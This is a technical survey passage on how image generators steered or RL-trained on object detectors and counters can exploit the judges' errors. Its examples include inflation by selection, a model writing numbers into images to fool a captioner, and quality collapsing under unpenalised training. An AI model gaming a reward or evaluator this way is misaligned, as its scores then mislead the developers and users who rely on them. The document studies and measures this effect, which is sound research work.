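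The divergence term limits how far the steered pictures can move from the original model's, and a reward with a fixed range makes that limit easy to calculate. An mIoU lies between 0 and 1, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the reward-weighted distribution makes no kind of picture more than $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as before. If the original model draws a texture that fools the detector once in a billion pictures, the steered model would draw it at most once in about 45,000. This bound holds for the exact distribution but is not guaranteed for a sampler that overshoots it.

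The term does not correct the counter's errors on pictures that the original model draws often. Suppose the model draws seven apples in 4% of its pictures and five apples and two red balls in another 4%, and the counter returns seven for both. Both kinds of picture get the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and they remain equally common for every value of $\alpha$.

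When rewards have no upper limit, a large false gain is possible even if the steered model diverges little from the original. Suppose one picture in a million triggers a scoring fault and scores 1,000, while the others average 0. If steering makes that picture appear 1% of the time, the average reward rises to about 10, but the divergence is only 0.08. By comparison, choosing the better of two random pictures produces a divergence of 0.19. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some models can reach an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence while being no better than the original.

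They also show that this effect doesn't occur when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, or when the reward has an upper limit. Two language reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. But they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and the errors in the red balls example aren't.

### Three reasons why evaluators disagree

After steering, the seen reward may improve much more than other scores. This can happen because selection inflates the reward, because steering exploits the judge's errors, or because the evaluators measure different things. Each cause should produce a different pattern of scores. The table uses invented averages for prompts that request 40 objects. MAE is the counting error, and ImageReward stands for overall preference.

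| | MAE, counter used for steering | MAE, people | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| Inflation by selection | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Exploitation of errors | 1.0 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Different properties | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

When selection inflates the steering counter's score, the score based on human counts also improves, but by less. Running the same counter again on the chosen picture won't reveal the gap, because a deterministic program repeats the same error. If very large errors are rare, adding candidates should improve both scores and widen the gap between them.

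When steering exploits the scoring model's errors, accuracy according to human counts doesn't improve and may get worse. Other measures and the look of the images often suffer too. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* reports this pattern from training on a preference model. The gap should become clearer as steering gets stronger, and accuracy according to human counts may improve at first, then stall or worsen while the reward used for steering keeps rising. Best-of-N sampling can produce the same pattern if the scoring model's errors have heavy tails, so exploitation can occur without gradients.

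A fall in ImageReward doesn't by itself show that steering has exploited a counter, because ImageReward measures preference rather than the number of objects. The steered pictures may really contain 40 objects but look crowded or plain. All the counts would then agree, and only the preference score would differ. Whether the more accurate count justifies the lower preference score depends on what the user wants. Showing that steering exploited the counter requires another measure of the count, preferably by people.

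These causes can occur together. Steering may correct the count in some pictures and exploit the scoring model's errors in others, and the averages would then resemble those from inflation by selection. Inspecting individual pictures can help distinguish exploitation from inflation. Inflation should leave ordinary miscounts like those in unsteered pictures, while exploitation may leave the same odd feature in many pictures, such as faint traces of extra apples.

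The held-out detector also misses objects, so it marks many correct pictures as wrong. Its accuracy can therefore be low even when steering has worked. The useful measure is how far that accuracy rises above the same detector's accuracy on unsteered pictures.

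## What do other evaluators say about images steered by a detector or counter?

Yoon and colleagues provide the most complete comparison, scoring their steered images with both the model used as the reward and a second model of the same kind. Their layout test has 50 cases from the spatial part of HRS-Benchmark, each with a prompt and requested boxes. The reward is the mIoU computed from Grounding DINO's boxes, and another detector, Salience DETR, provides a held-out mIoU. The count test has 40 cases with 20 kinds of object and requested numbers up to 90. T2ICount provides the reward, and CountGD provides the held-out count.

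Both tests used two generators that need few steps, FLUX.1-schnell and SANA-Sprint. Each SMC method could use 1,000 evaluations per image. TDS and DAS used them all on 40 candidates that started from ordinary noise (DAS phases in the reward). Ψ-Sampler used half to find good starting noise, then ran SMC with 20 candidates. DPS, which follows the reward gradient for a single image, took only 50 steps. The results don't include unsteered images, so DPS is the closest to a baseline, but the other methods used far more compute, which could also explain differences between their results and those of DPS.

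### Layouts

| mIoU | FLUX, seen detector | FLUX, held-out detector | SANA-Sprint, seen detector | SANA-Sprint, held-out detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 0.166 | 0.215 | 0.144 | 0.229 |
| DAS | 0.363 | 0.342 | 0.338 | 0.343 |
| TDS | 0.417 | 0.402 | 0.403 | 0.405 |
| Ψ-Sampler | 0.467 | 0.471 | 0.429 | 0.432 |

Salience DETR, the held-out detector, ranks the four methods in the same order as Grounding DINO on both generators and gives Ψ-Sampler practically the same score. On FLUX, Ψ-Sampler's gain over TDS is slightly larger with Salience DETR (0.069) than with Grounding DINO (0.050).

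Similar final scores don't rule out inflation, because Salience DETR already gave the DPS pictures higher scores. From DPS to Ψ-Sampler, the held-out gain is 85% of the seen gain on FLUX and 71% on SANA-Sprint. Selection may have inflated the seen score a little, or Salience DETR may score badly placed objects higher. Either way, most of the improvement also appears with a second detector, so Ψ-Sampler is unlikely to be exploiting errors peculiar to Grounding DINO on a large scale. Errors that the two detectors share are harder to exclude, because both learned from photographs with labelled boxes and no people checked the pictures.

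Layout is also far from solved. An IoU of 0.47 corresponds to a box of the right size shifted sideways by 36% of its width.

ImageReward and VQAScore also rose. On FLUX, ImageReward went from 0.705 with DPS to 1.035 with Ψ-Sampler, and VQAScore from 0.684 to 0.810. These gains can't confirm that the objects are placed correctly, but they suggest that the pictures match their prompts better and are no less appealing. Top-K-of-N, a simpler method that draws many starting noises and keeps those with the highest reward, had the highest VQAScore on FLUX, 0.855. Its boxes fit less well than Ψ-Sampler's on both detectors. This is probably because VQAScore measures something other than box fit, though with 50 cases a gap of this size could also be due to chance.

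Yoon and colleagues provide further evidence against overfitting. They varied the step size of the noise search and scored the estimated pictures before SMC began. The two detectors' scores rose and fell together. This suggests that the noise search itself does not overfit, but it is little evidence about the selection that follows.

### Counts that are almost perfect on one counter

The agreement is much weaker for counts. The table includes MALA, which works like Ψ-Sampler but searches for starting noise with a standard gradient-based method that must take very small steps.

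| | FLUX, seen loss | FLUX, held-out MAE | FLUX, held-out exact | SANA-Sprint, seen loss | SANA-Sprint, held-out MAE | SANA-Sprint, held-out exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 14.187 | 15.7 | 0% | 11.290 | 12.3 | 0% |
| TDS | 1.804 | 5.3 | 27.5% | 0.110 | 3.475 | 30.0% |
| DAS | 1.151 | 4.175 | 15.0% | 0.122 | 4.55 | 22.5% |
| MALA | 1.601 | 3.575 | 25.0% | 0.148 | 2.375 | 30.0% |
| Ψ-Sampler | 0.850 | 2.925 | 32.5% | 0.027 | 2.175 | 32.5% |

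The seen column gives the average smooth L1 loss, not an MAE. For a single picture, a loss $L$ below 0.5 means an error of $\sqrt{2L}$, and a larger loss means an error of $L + 0.5$. Plotted against the loss, the error rises steeply at first and then less steeply. For any curve of this shape, the average error can't exceed the error that corresponds to the average loss. For Ψ-Sampler on SANA-Sprint,

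$$\text{mean error} \le \sqrt{2 \times 0.027} \approx 0.23$$

For example, two pictures with losses of 0 and 0.054 have an average loss of 0.027. Their errors are 0 and 0.33, which average 0.16. The average error reaches the bound of 0.23 only if all pictures have the same loss.

The same figure also limits how many pictures can be wrong according to T2ICount. The losses of the 40 pictures add up to 1.08. A picture whose density map is off by half an object or more has a loss of at least 0.125, so there can be at most eight such pictures. Rounded to whole numbers, T2ICount's sums would therefore match the requested count for at least 32 of the 40 pictures (80%), while CountGD's counts match it for 13.

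The two counters must therefore differ by at least 2.175 − 0.23, or about 1.9 objects per picture on average. If every picture contains the requested number, CountGD is off by 2.2 objects on average and T2ICount is nearly perfect. If CountGD is right, T2ICount is off by about two. Without human counts, we can't tell which counter is wrong, or whether both are.

The seen figure is almost certainly inflated to some extent. Nothing in T2ICount's results on photographs suggests that it is accurate to within a quarter of an object. When a sampler brings the counter's sum closer to the target than the counter normally is to the truth, part of the remaining improvement must come from fitting the counter's errors. We can't tell from the seen loss how much the true counts differ from the request.

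However, CountGD's ordinary errors could explain the whole held-out MAE. Suppose CountGD's count is always off by two objects, too high as often as too low. For pictures that are 12 objects short, it would measure shortfalls of 10 and 14, which average 12, so its errors wouldn't affect the MAE. For pictures with the correct count, it would measure an error of 2 every time. As steering improves, the held-out MAE would fall and then level off at 2, even if every picture were correct.

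This would also explain why the counters seem to give similar results for the DPS pictures. On SANA-Sprint, the loss of 11.290 corresponds to an average error of 11.3 to 11.8 objects, close to CountGD's 12.3. So a relative gap that widens as errors shrink does not prove exploitation.

In absolute terms, most of the improvement also appears when CountGD, the held-out counter, measures the error. Switching from DPS to Ψ-Sampler on SANA-Sprint reduces the count error by 11.1 to 11.8 objects when measured with T2ICount and by 10.1 with CountGD. On FLUX, the reductions are 12.8 to 13.8 with T2ICount and 12.8 with CountGD. ImageReward rises slightly on both generators. If steering had worked mainly by exploiting T2ICount's mistakes, the error measured with CountGD would probably have stopped falling much earlier. Some images may still contain half-formed objects that T2ICount counts, and the averages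 would hide them.

CountGD doesn't confirm the last part of the improvement in seen loss. Ψ-Sampler's seen loss is 31 times lower on SANA-Sprint than on FLUX, but its held-out MAE is only a quarter lower and the number of pictures with exactly the right count is the same. The generators differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, a reader who saw only the seen loss would expect SANA-Sprint's pictures to be almost flawless, but CountGD finds an error in 27 of 40.

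### When the ranking changes

On FLUX, DAS beats TDS on the seen loss and on CountGD's MAE but has fewer exact counts, 6 out of 40 compared with 11. The MAE and the exact accuracy both come from the same CountGD counts, so this is not a disagreement between evaluators. DAS has the lower MAE because its misses are smaller. Its 34 inexact images are off by 4.9 objects on average, while TDS's 29 are off by 7.3. The two generators in the first section's example differ in the same way. The gap in exact counts is only five images and may not recur, and on SANA-Sprint TDS does better than DAS on all three measures.

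A different change of rank occurs on both generators. DAS has a lower seen loss than MALA but a higher held-out MAE, 4.175 against 3.575 on FLUX and 4.55 against 2.375 on SANA-Sprint. DAS puts its whole budget into SMC, whereas MALA spends half on the starting noise. Yoon and colleagues also varied this share directly for Ψ-Sampler on FLUX, keeping the total budget fixed:

| Share of budget spent on starting noise | Candidates in SMC | Seen loss | Held-out MAE | Held-out exact |
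|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 | 0.804 | 3.6 | 25.0% |
| 50% | 20 | 0.850 | 2.925 | 32.5% |
| 75% | 10 | 1.892 | 3.7 | 30.0% |

Raising the number of candidates in SMC from 10 to 30 cuts the seen loss by more than half, but the error measured by CountGD barely changes. In Top-K-of-N, reducing the share for the starting noise from 50% to 25% improves the seen loss from 1.077 to 1.021 but worsens the held-out MAE from 3.675 to 4.6.

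SMC may therefore improve T2ICount's sum more than it improves the number of objects. Inflation by selection is a plausible cause, because SMC uses the same counter to choose among more candidates. Late gradient pushes that add faint traces of objects would produce the same pattern, and these scores can't distinguish the two causes. The pattern is also tentative, because the difference between an MAE of 3.6 and one of 2.925 is 27 objects over 40 pictures, which a single very bad picture could account for.

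Exact accuracy is even less stable. Yoon and colleagues describe the 75% share as the worst on every reward metric, but for Top-K-of-N it has the highest exact accuracy as well as the highest MAE (5.65). The number of pictures with exactly the right count goes from 9 to 5 to 10 as the share rises from 25% to 50% to 75%, with no obvious reason for the dip.

Ψ-Sampler's 32.5% is 13 of 40 pictures, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 48%. It produced the exact count in only two more pictures than TDS on FLUX and one more on SANA-Sprint. Its lower MAE on both generators is better evidence in its favor.

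### Scores that barely respond to the count

In the same count test, VQAScore hardly distinguishes success from failure. On FLUX, the DPS images have a VQAScore of 0.957, despite having no exact counts and an average error of 15.7 objects when measured with CountGD. The Ψ-Sampler images score 0.951, with 13 exact counts and an average error of 2.9 objects. On SANA-Sprint, the DPS images score 0.920 and the Ψ-Sampler images score 0.930.

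A picture full of blueberries probably scores well on a prompt for 60 blueberries, whether it shows 45 or 60. Scores near 0.95 also leave little room for an increase. This disagreement probably arises because the evaluators measure different things. The stable VQAScore does show that steering hasn't replaced the blueberries with something unrecognisable.

ImageReward varies more, but it doesn't track count accuracy. On FLUX, DPS scores 0.746 and TDS 0.656, even though TDS's average error is a third as large. DAS comes closest to the profile expected from exploitation. It has the third-lowest seen loss of the eight methods tested, but few exact counts and the lowest ImageReward (0.507) and VQAScore (0.907). However, its held-out MAE is 11.5 objects lower than DPS's, and its ImageReward on SANA-Sprint is the second highest. Chance, or a human preference for less crowded pictures, would explain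 the low scores as well as exploitation would.

### PATHS

Oh and colleagues tested PATHS on FLUX.1-schnell with the same budget and seen rewards. They generated two images for each of 25 layout prompts and three for each of 20 count prompts. Prompts are "complex" if they specify four boxes or at least 25 objects. The Best-of-4 control runs four independent noise searches and keeps the one with the highest average reward, so it has as many searches as PATHS but no swaps between them.

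| Subset | Measure | TDS | Ψ-Sampler | Best-of-4 | PATHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layouts (30 images) | mIoU, seen | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.428 | 0.450 |
| | mIoU, held-out | 0.390 | 0.365 | 0.411 | 0.428 |
| | ImageReward | 0.689 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.820 |
| | VQAScore | 0.864 | 0.844 | 0.893 | 0.858 |
| Complex layouts (20 images) | mIoU, seen | 0.261 | 0.239 | 0.265 | 0.266 |
| | mIoU, held-out | 0.287 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.274 |
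| | ImageReward | 1.034 | 0.625 | 0.781 | 1.411 |
| | VQAScore | 0.618 | 0.580 | 0.588 | 0.706 |
| Simple counts (30 images) | Count loss, seen | 1.305 | 0.644 | 0.763 | 0.963 |
| | ImageReward | −0.159 | −0.007 | 0.019 | 0.286 |
| | VQAScore | 0.555 | 0.673 | 0.696 | 0.681 |
| Complex counts (30 images) | Count loss, seen | 3.250 | 4.181 | 2.463 | 1.725 |
| | ImageReward | −0.300 | 0.104 | 0.170 | 0.202 |
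| | VQAScore | 0.546 | 0.616 | 0.608 | 0.657 |

Over all 50 layout images, PATHS leads on the seen mIoU (0.376) and on all three held-out measures, including Salience DETR's mIoU (0.366). The results are less consistent within subsets. On simple layouts, PATHS scores highest with both detectors, but Best-of-4 scores highest on ImageReward and VQAScore, again most likely because the detectors measure something different from the other two.

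Oh and colleagues designed PATHS for complex layouts and find its clearest gains there, in ImageReward and VQAScore. In box fit, PATHS is only 0.001 ahead of Best-of-4 on either detector, and TDS has the highest held-out mIoU. PATHS may produce better pictures of the four objects without placing them any better. Even its large lead in ImageReward should be treated with caution, because it is based on 20 images from ten prompts. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, changing only how Top-K-of-N divided its budget moved the average ImageReward on layouts from 0.957 to 1.142, while the seen mIoU changed by at most 0.001.

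The count test has no second counter, which matters most for the simple counts, where Ψ-Sampler has the lower seen loss but PATHS has the higher ImageReward, by a margin that corresponds to a predicted preference of about 57%. This could be because Ψ-Sampler's counts are really better and its pictures less attractive, or because T2ICount's errors happen to favour its pictures. Even the seen ranking is uncertain once the losses are converted to objects, because the ranges for the average error overlap, at 0.64 to 1.14 for Ψ-Sampler and 0.96 to 1.46 for PATHS.

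On complex counts, PATHS does better on every measure. Some of its gain is probably real, because in the earlier tests CountGD confirmed most of the improvement from steering the same generator with the same reward. The ImageReward and VQAScore results suggest that the pictures didn't get worse, but only another count could show how large the gain is.

The choice of temperatures also gives PATHS an advantage on the seen reward, just as choosing a picture by that reward does. Oh and colleagues compared several sets of temperatures and adopted those with the highest average final reward, which were 1, 2, 4 and 8 for layouts and 1, 4, 16 and 64 for counts. They acknowledge that they didn't use separate prompts for this choice.

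The overall count losses for TDS and DAS (2.083 and 1.786) don't match the averages of their two 30-image halves (2.28 and 2.01), while those for the other three methods do. PATHS has the lowest overall loss, 1.344, whichever figures are used for TDS and DAS.

### Do the rankings repeat?

Because both papers tested TDS and Ψ-Sampler on the same generator, each partly checks the other, and the results conflict:

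| | Yoon and colleagues: TDS | Yoon and colleagues: Ψ-Sampler | Oh and colleagues: TDS | Oh and colleagues: Ψ-Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU, held-out | 0.402 | 0.471 | 0.348 | 0.325 |
| Count loss, seen | 1.804 | 0.850 | 2.083 | 2.412 |

Ψ-Sampler clearly beats TDS in the first paper but loses to it on both tasks in the second. The papers use different prompts, and details of the implementation may also differ. Each paper also reports the best results for its own method, which is common when developers run their rivals' methods. The evidence that Ψ-Sampler's search for starting noise helps is therefore weaker than the first paper alone suggests.

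In a third comparison, Hwang and colleagues used PickScore, a model of human preferences, as the reward. Ψ-Sampler reached a seen score of 0.2120, below the 0.2146 of plain best-of-N with the same budget. PickScore has little to do with counts or boxes, but the more elaborate search again did no better than the simpler one.

VQAScore's similar results across methods also don't fully repeat in the second FLUX count test. The score was above 0.9 for every method in the first test but ranges from 0.549 for TDS to 0.669 for PATHS in the second. Different prompts or a different VQA model could explain the lower scores. VQAScore still doesn't track count accuracy, since DAS has a lower overall count loss than Ψ-Sampler but also a lower VQAScore (0.553 against 0.645).

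### Selection without gradients

All the rewards so far supplied gradients, but Kim and colleagues used one that can't, so their sampler could only select among candidates. They took 100 prompts from the numeracy part of T2I-CompBench++ and counted the objects in each image with Grounding DINO and SAM. The reward was the negative sum of the squared differences between the counted and requested numbers. If a prompt asked for three cats and two dogs and the image had four cats and two dogs, the reward would be −1. Their method, Rollover Budget Forcing, moves to the next denoising step as soon as it finds a candidate better than the current one, and saves the unused evaluations for later steps.

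With the preferred way of adding randomness to FLUX, the selection methods achieved four to six times the unsteered model's exact count accuracy, and Rollover Budget Forcing did best. Unlike the other count tests, this one includes the unsteered generator. But the paper includes no mention of a second detector, and the accuracy appears to be based on the same detections as the reward. VQAScore is the only held-out measure of how well the images match their prompts.

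A gain of this size can be largely real and still overstate the final accuracy. Suppose the detector, like the counter in the previous section's example, passes 90% of correct pictures and 10% of wrong ones. If the unsteered model is right in 10% of pictures, selecting pictures that pass could raise measured accuracy from 18% to 100%, while true accuracy would rise fivefold, from 10% to 50%. Inflation by selection is the obvious concern in this test, and measuring it requires another count.

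In a separate test, Kim and colleagues used VQAScore computed with CLIP-FlanT5 as the reward on 121 complex prompts. VQAScore also improved when computed with InstructBLIP, which wasn't used for the reward, and an automatic aesthetic score stayed close to that of the unsteered model. These results don't show that counts improved, because the prompts combine several skills.

### Changing only the number of candidates

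Most of these comparisons change the sampler, the starting noise and the number of candidates together, which makes it hard to find the cause of a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues come closer to isolating one factor. NoiseTilt, their method, alters the reward gradient until it resembles ordinary random noise and mixes it into the noise that the sampler adds at each step. They ran it once per prompt with 25 evaluations, then with a budget of 500, which allows the sampler to choose the best of 20 runs. They report that it also works with counting rewards, but the comparison below uses an aesthetic score as the reward:

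| | Aesthetic score (seen) | ImageReward | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.028 | 1.054 | 0.964 |
| NoiseTilt, one run | 7.451 | 1.257 | 0.973 |
| NoiseTilt, best of 20 runs | 7.966 | 1.167 | 0.961 |

A single steered run improves the seen score (the reward), ImageReward and VQAScore. Selecting the best of 20 raises the seen score further but lowers the other two, although ImageReward stays above its unsteered value. PickScore and HPSv2, two other preference models, hardly change.

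Even this doesn't establish reward hacking. The aesthetic score is computed without the prompt, so it may be higher for pictures that really are more beautiful but suit the prompt less well. With PickScore as the reward, the same extra selection raised ImageReward from 0.526 to 0.737 and lowered VQAScore from 0.821 to 0.802. The effect on a held-out score depends on how much that score has in common with the reward.

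For counts, the equivalent experiment would have people count the objects in the chosen pictures as the number of candidates increases. None of the published scores from these four papers includes human counts of steered pictures, so the scores do not separate hacking from inflation or from the held-out counter's own mistakes.

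## What happens when a model is trained on a detector's score?

Steering doesn't change the generator, so it draws as it did before once the program stops using the counter. Reinforcement learning uses the judge's score to change the generator's weights, the numbers inside its neural network. The developer runs the judge only during training, but every later picture reflects what the judge rewarded, including any errors that raised the score.

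### From scores to weights

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted a training method from language models to flow models. For each prompt, the program generates a group of images (24 in their experiments), scores them all and compares each score with the rest of the group. If image $i$ has reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

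where $G$ is the size of the group and std the standard deviation. For a prompt that requests $r$ objects, the reward is $1 - |c - r|/r$, where $c$ is the detector's count. Suppose the prompt asks for four apples and the group has six images:

| Picture | Detector's count | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four apples | 4 | 1 | +1.22 |
| Three apples and a red ball | 4 | 1 | +1.22 |
| Three apples | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
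| Five apples | 5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Two apples | 2 | 0.5 | −1.22 |
| Six apples | 6 | 0.5 | −1.22 |

Training makes the denoising steps behind the first two pictures more probable and those behind the last two less probable. This requires a probability for each step, so Liu and colleagues add random noise to the flow model's steps, much as Kim and colleagues did for steering. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability of step $t$ under the updated weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the image. The program then maximises the average, over all images and steps, of

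$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

The clipping removes any benefit from changing a step's probability by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the rewarded direction in one update. $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty on $D_{\text{KL}}$, the divergence from the original model. For these steps, the divergence is the squared distance between the two models' mean next pictures, divided by twice the variance of the added noise.

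The judge only has to supply a number, not a gradient, so a thresholded detector works. But if every image in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used some prompts on which the original model never succeeded, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". They attribute the improvement on these prompts to what the model learned from other prompts.

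### An error becomes a habit

Training reinforces the picture with the red ball as strongly as the correct one. Choosing that picture in best-of-N would spoil one image, but a training update makes a ball among the fruit more likely in later pictures, perhaps even when the prompt asks for oranges. The detector then rewards more such pictures in the next group. If the generator produces a ball more easily than a fourth apple, pictures with the ball may become common faster than pictures with the correct count.

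Training also changes which errors matter. Steering can benefit from an accident, such as one picture that the counter misreads. In training, such accidents tend to average out over thousands of images, while errors tied to a feature the model can reliably reproduce remain. Testers also usually score fresh pictures from the trained model without picking the best ones, so the winner's curse no longer inflates each picture's score. A large gap between the seen count and a held-out count is therefore a stronger sign of exploitation after training than after selection.

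Black and colleagues found an early example with counts, though their reward came from LLaVA, a visual question-answering model, rather than a detector. LLaVA wrote a short description of each picture, and a program measured how closely the description matched the prompt. When they trained Stable Diffusion on prompts of the form "n animals", it began writing the requested number into the pictures. One image shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA took the count from the writing, so the reward could rise while the number of animals stayed wrong.

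The paper illustrates this behaviour but doesn't report how often it occurred. The same trick wouldn't work on a detector that draws a box around each turtle, but such a detector makes other errors that the generator could learn to exploit.

In another test, Black and colleagues trained one model on four prompts with ImageReward as the reward. For "four wolves in the park", the only counting prompt, a held-out aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 evaluations of the reward. They describe the damage as not severe, and the aesthetic score doesn't measure whether the images showed the right number of wolves. They used no divergence penalty in this work. For their example images, they chose by eye the last version of each model before it deteriorated. The project page for *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* says that longer training eventually destroyed all meaningful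 content under every reward they tried.

### Training on GenEval

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium on GenEval's detector and colour checks. They generated the training prompts with GenEval's own scripts and removed any that matched a test prompt, even if the two objects were in reverse order. Prompts testing positions or counts made up 12 of every 17 training prompts because the original model was weak at both. On position and colour prompts, the model received part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right position or colour.

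| GenEval task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 98% | 100% |
| Two objects | 78% | 99% |
| Counting | 50% | 95% |
| Colours | 81% | 92% |
| Position | 24% | 99% |
| Attribute binding | 52% | 86% |
| Overall | 63% | 95% |

To see what else had changed, they scored pictures for DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to GenEval's templates. DeQA measures distortions and other visible defects, and PickScore and UnifiedReward, like ImageReward, estimate how much people would like a picture. Higher is better for every score:

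| | Original model | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (seen) | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 4.93 | 5.25 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.16 | 22.37 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 2.94 | 3.51 |

The two trained models have the same GenEval score, but the one trained without the penalty produces visibly worse pictures. The score doesn't reflect this because GenEval's detector only has to recognise the objects. The models' ImageReward scores differ by 0.59, which corresponds to a predicted chance of about 64% that the picture from the model trained with the penalty would be preferred.

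The penalty did more than stop training early. The penalised model took longer to reach 0.95, but its picture quality was nearly intact when it did. Black and colleagues had cited a suggestion from language-model research that such penalties might be equivalent to early stopping, and this result is evidence against that for image generators.

Diversity fell most when Liu and colleagues trained on a different reward, PickScore, without the penalty. The pictures converged on one style, and different seeds gave nearly identical results. This training didn't lower the quality scores, probably because those scores resemble PickScore. For the GenEval reward, the paper reports numbers for the loss of quality but only example images for the loss of diversity.

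Liu and colleagues conclude that very little reward hacking occurred, but acknowledge occasional cases on certain prompts even with the penalty. The DrawBench scores support the claim that the pictures remained attractive. They don't measure whether the objects are right, so they couldn't reveal whether the model had learned to draw objects that the detector wrongly counts as apples.

### What a GenEval score of 95% means when GenEval was the reward

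The trained model's score of 95% is higher than a perfect generator would get if the detector made its usual mistakes. A 15% error rate roughly fits GenEval's scores for other generators, and at that rate a model whose pictures were all correct would score 85%. To reach 95%, the trained model must produce correct pictures that the detector rejects less often, wrong pictures that it passes more often, or both.

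The first possibility is harmless to the user. GenEval's detector can misidentify a dining table that looks unlike those in the COCO photographs it was trained on. A generator trained on the detector's scores may learn to draw tables that look like COCO's. The pictures are still correct, but part of the increase in score comes from drawing tables the detector recognizes rather than from following prompts more often.

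That makes comparisons with other generators unfair. Liu and colleagues report that their model outperforms GPT-4o, which scores 84%. But GenEval gave Qwen-Image 81.4%, while people judged 92.4% of its pictures for the same prompts correct. A model trained on the test's detector may therefore score 95% on GenEval and still follow the prompts less often than a model that scores 81% without such training. Checking this would require people to judge the trained model's pictures, but the paper reports only automatic scores.

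New prompts can test whether the model learned a skill or memorised combinations of words. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others. Accuracy rose from 53% to 86% for counting and from 26% to 84% for position. A model trained to draw two to four objects also improved on requests for five or six, from 13% to 48%. The learning clearly carried over to new prompts, but GenEval's detector judged these pictures too, so the experiment can't reveal errors that the detector makes on all kinds of object.

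T2I-CompBench++ is a better check because it uses another detector and a stricter rule for left and right:

| T2I-CompBench++ | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in the flat image | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Positions in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Numbers | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |

The score for 2D positions nearly doubled on prompts unlike those in training, so much of the improvement is probably real. The score for counting rose less. This smaller gain doesn't prove that the 45-point counting gain on GenEval was inflated, because this benchmark, unlike GenEval, has prompts with up to eight objects and gives partial credit for near misses. But it does mean that nobody should expect 95% accuracy on counts outside GenEval's range of two to four.

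*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) examines the same training from another angle. Outside its counting task, GenEval ignores extra objects. The reward released with Flow-GRPO is stricter and reaches its maximum only when the detector finds each object exactly as often as the prompt requests. The paper scored some 53,000 images from three models under both rules:

| | Official GenEval rule | Strict rule |
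|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Trained with penalty | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Trained without penalty | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The share of images that passed the official rule despite surplus objects fell from 13% before training to less than 3% after. The official score therefore understates the improvement, with a gain of about 0.3 compared with 0.4 under the strict rule. In this respect, the reward was closer than the test to what most users want. However, both rules use the same detections, so an object wrongly detected as an apple would count as an apple under either.

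### A detector, a preference score and a multimodal judge compared

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* compares several rewards on one generator, Janus-Pro, which builds a picture from a sequence of codes much as a language model builds a text. The researchers trained separate copies on Grounding DINO, on the preference model HPS, on both together, and on ORM, a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. Each run had about 3,000 steps, and the researchers tracked the scores of all these judges along with several others. With the version of Janus-Pro that has one billion parameters, they found:

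| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA |
| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Grounding DINO, ORM |

Training on HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier but smaller gains. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The curves for HPS training stop at 1,200 steps because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards. In the seven-billion-parameter version, training on Grounding DINO also raised the ORM score, but HPS, Aesthetic Score and DeQA did not improve.

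The HPS model's pictures have bright, oversaturated colours and striking backgrounds. The models trained on Grounding DINO or ORM draw simpler scenes with the objects in the centre, which makes the objects easy to detect but reduces realism and variety. Under every reward, the researchers also found distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged objects, such as a human body with a bear's head.

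They then tested whether the judges notice such faults. They assembled 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, one with a visible fault and one without, and recorded which picture each judge scored higher:

| Judge | Prefers the sound picture | Tie | Prefers the faulty picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
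| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |

Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 71% of pairs. When the scores differed, the picture without the fault scored higher in 46 of 59 cases. The main problem is therefore tied scores. If two images in a training group differ only in a bent chair leg and have equal scores, they get equal advantages, and the update does not favour the straight leg. The Aesthetic Score is worse because it more often gives the faulty picture the higher score.

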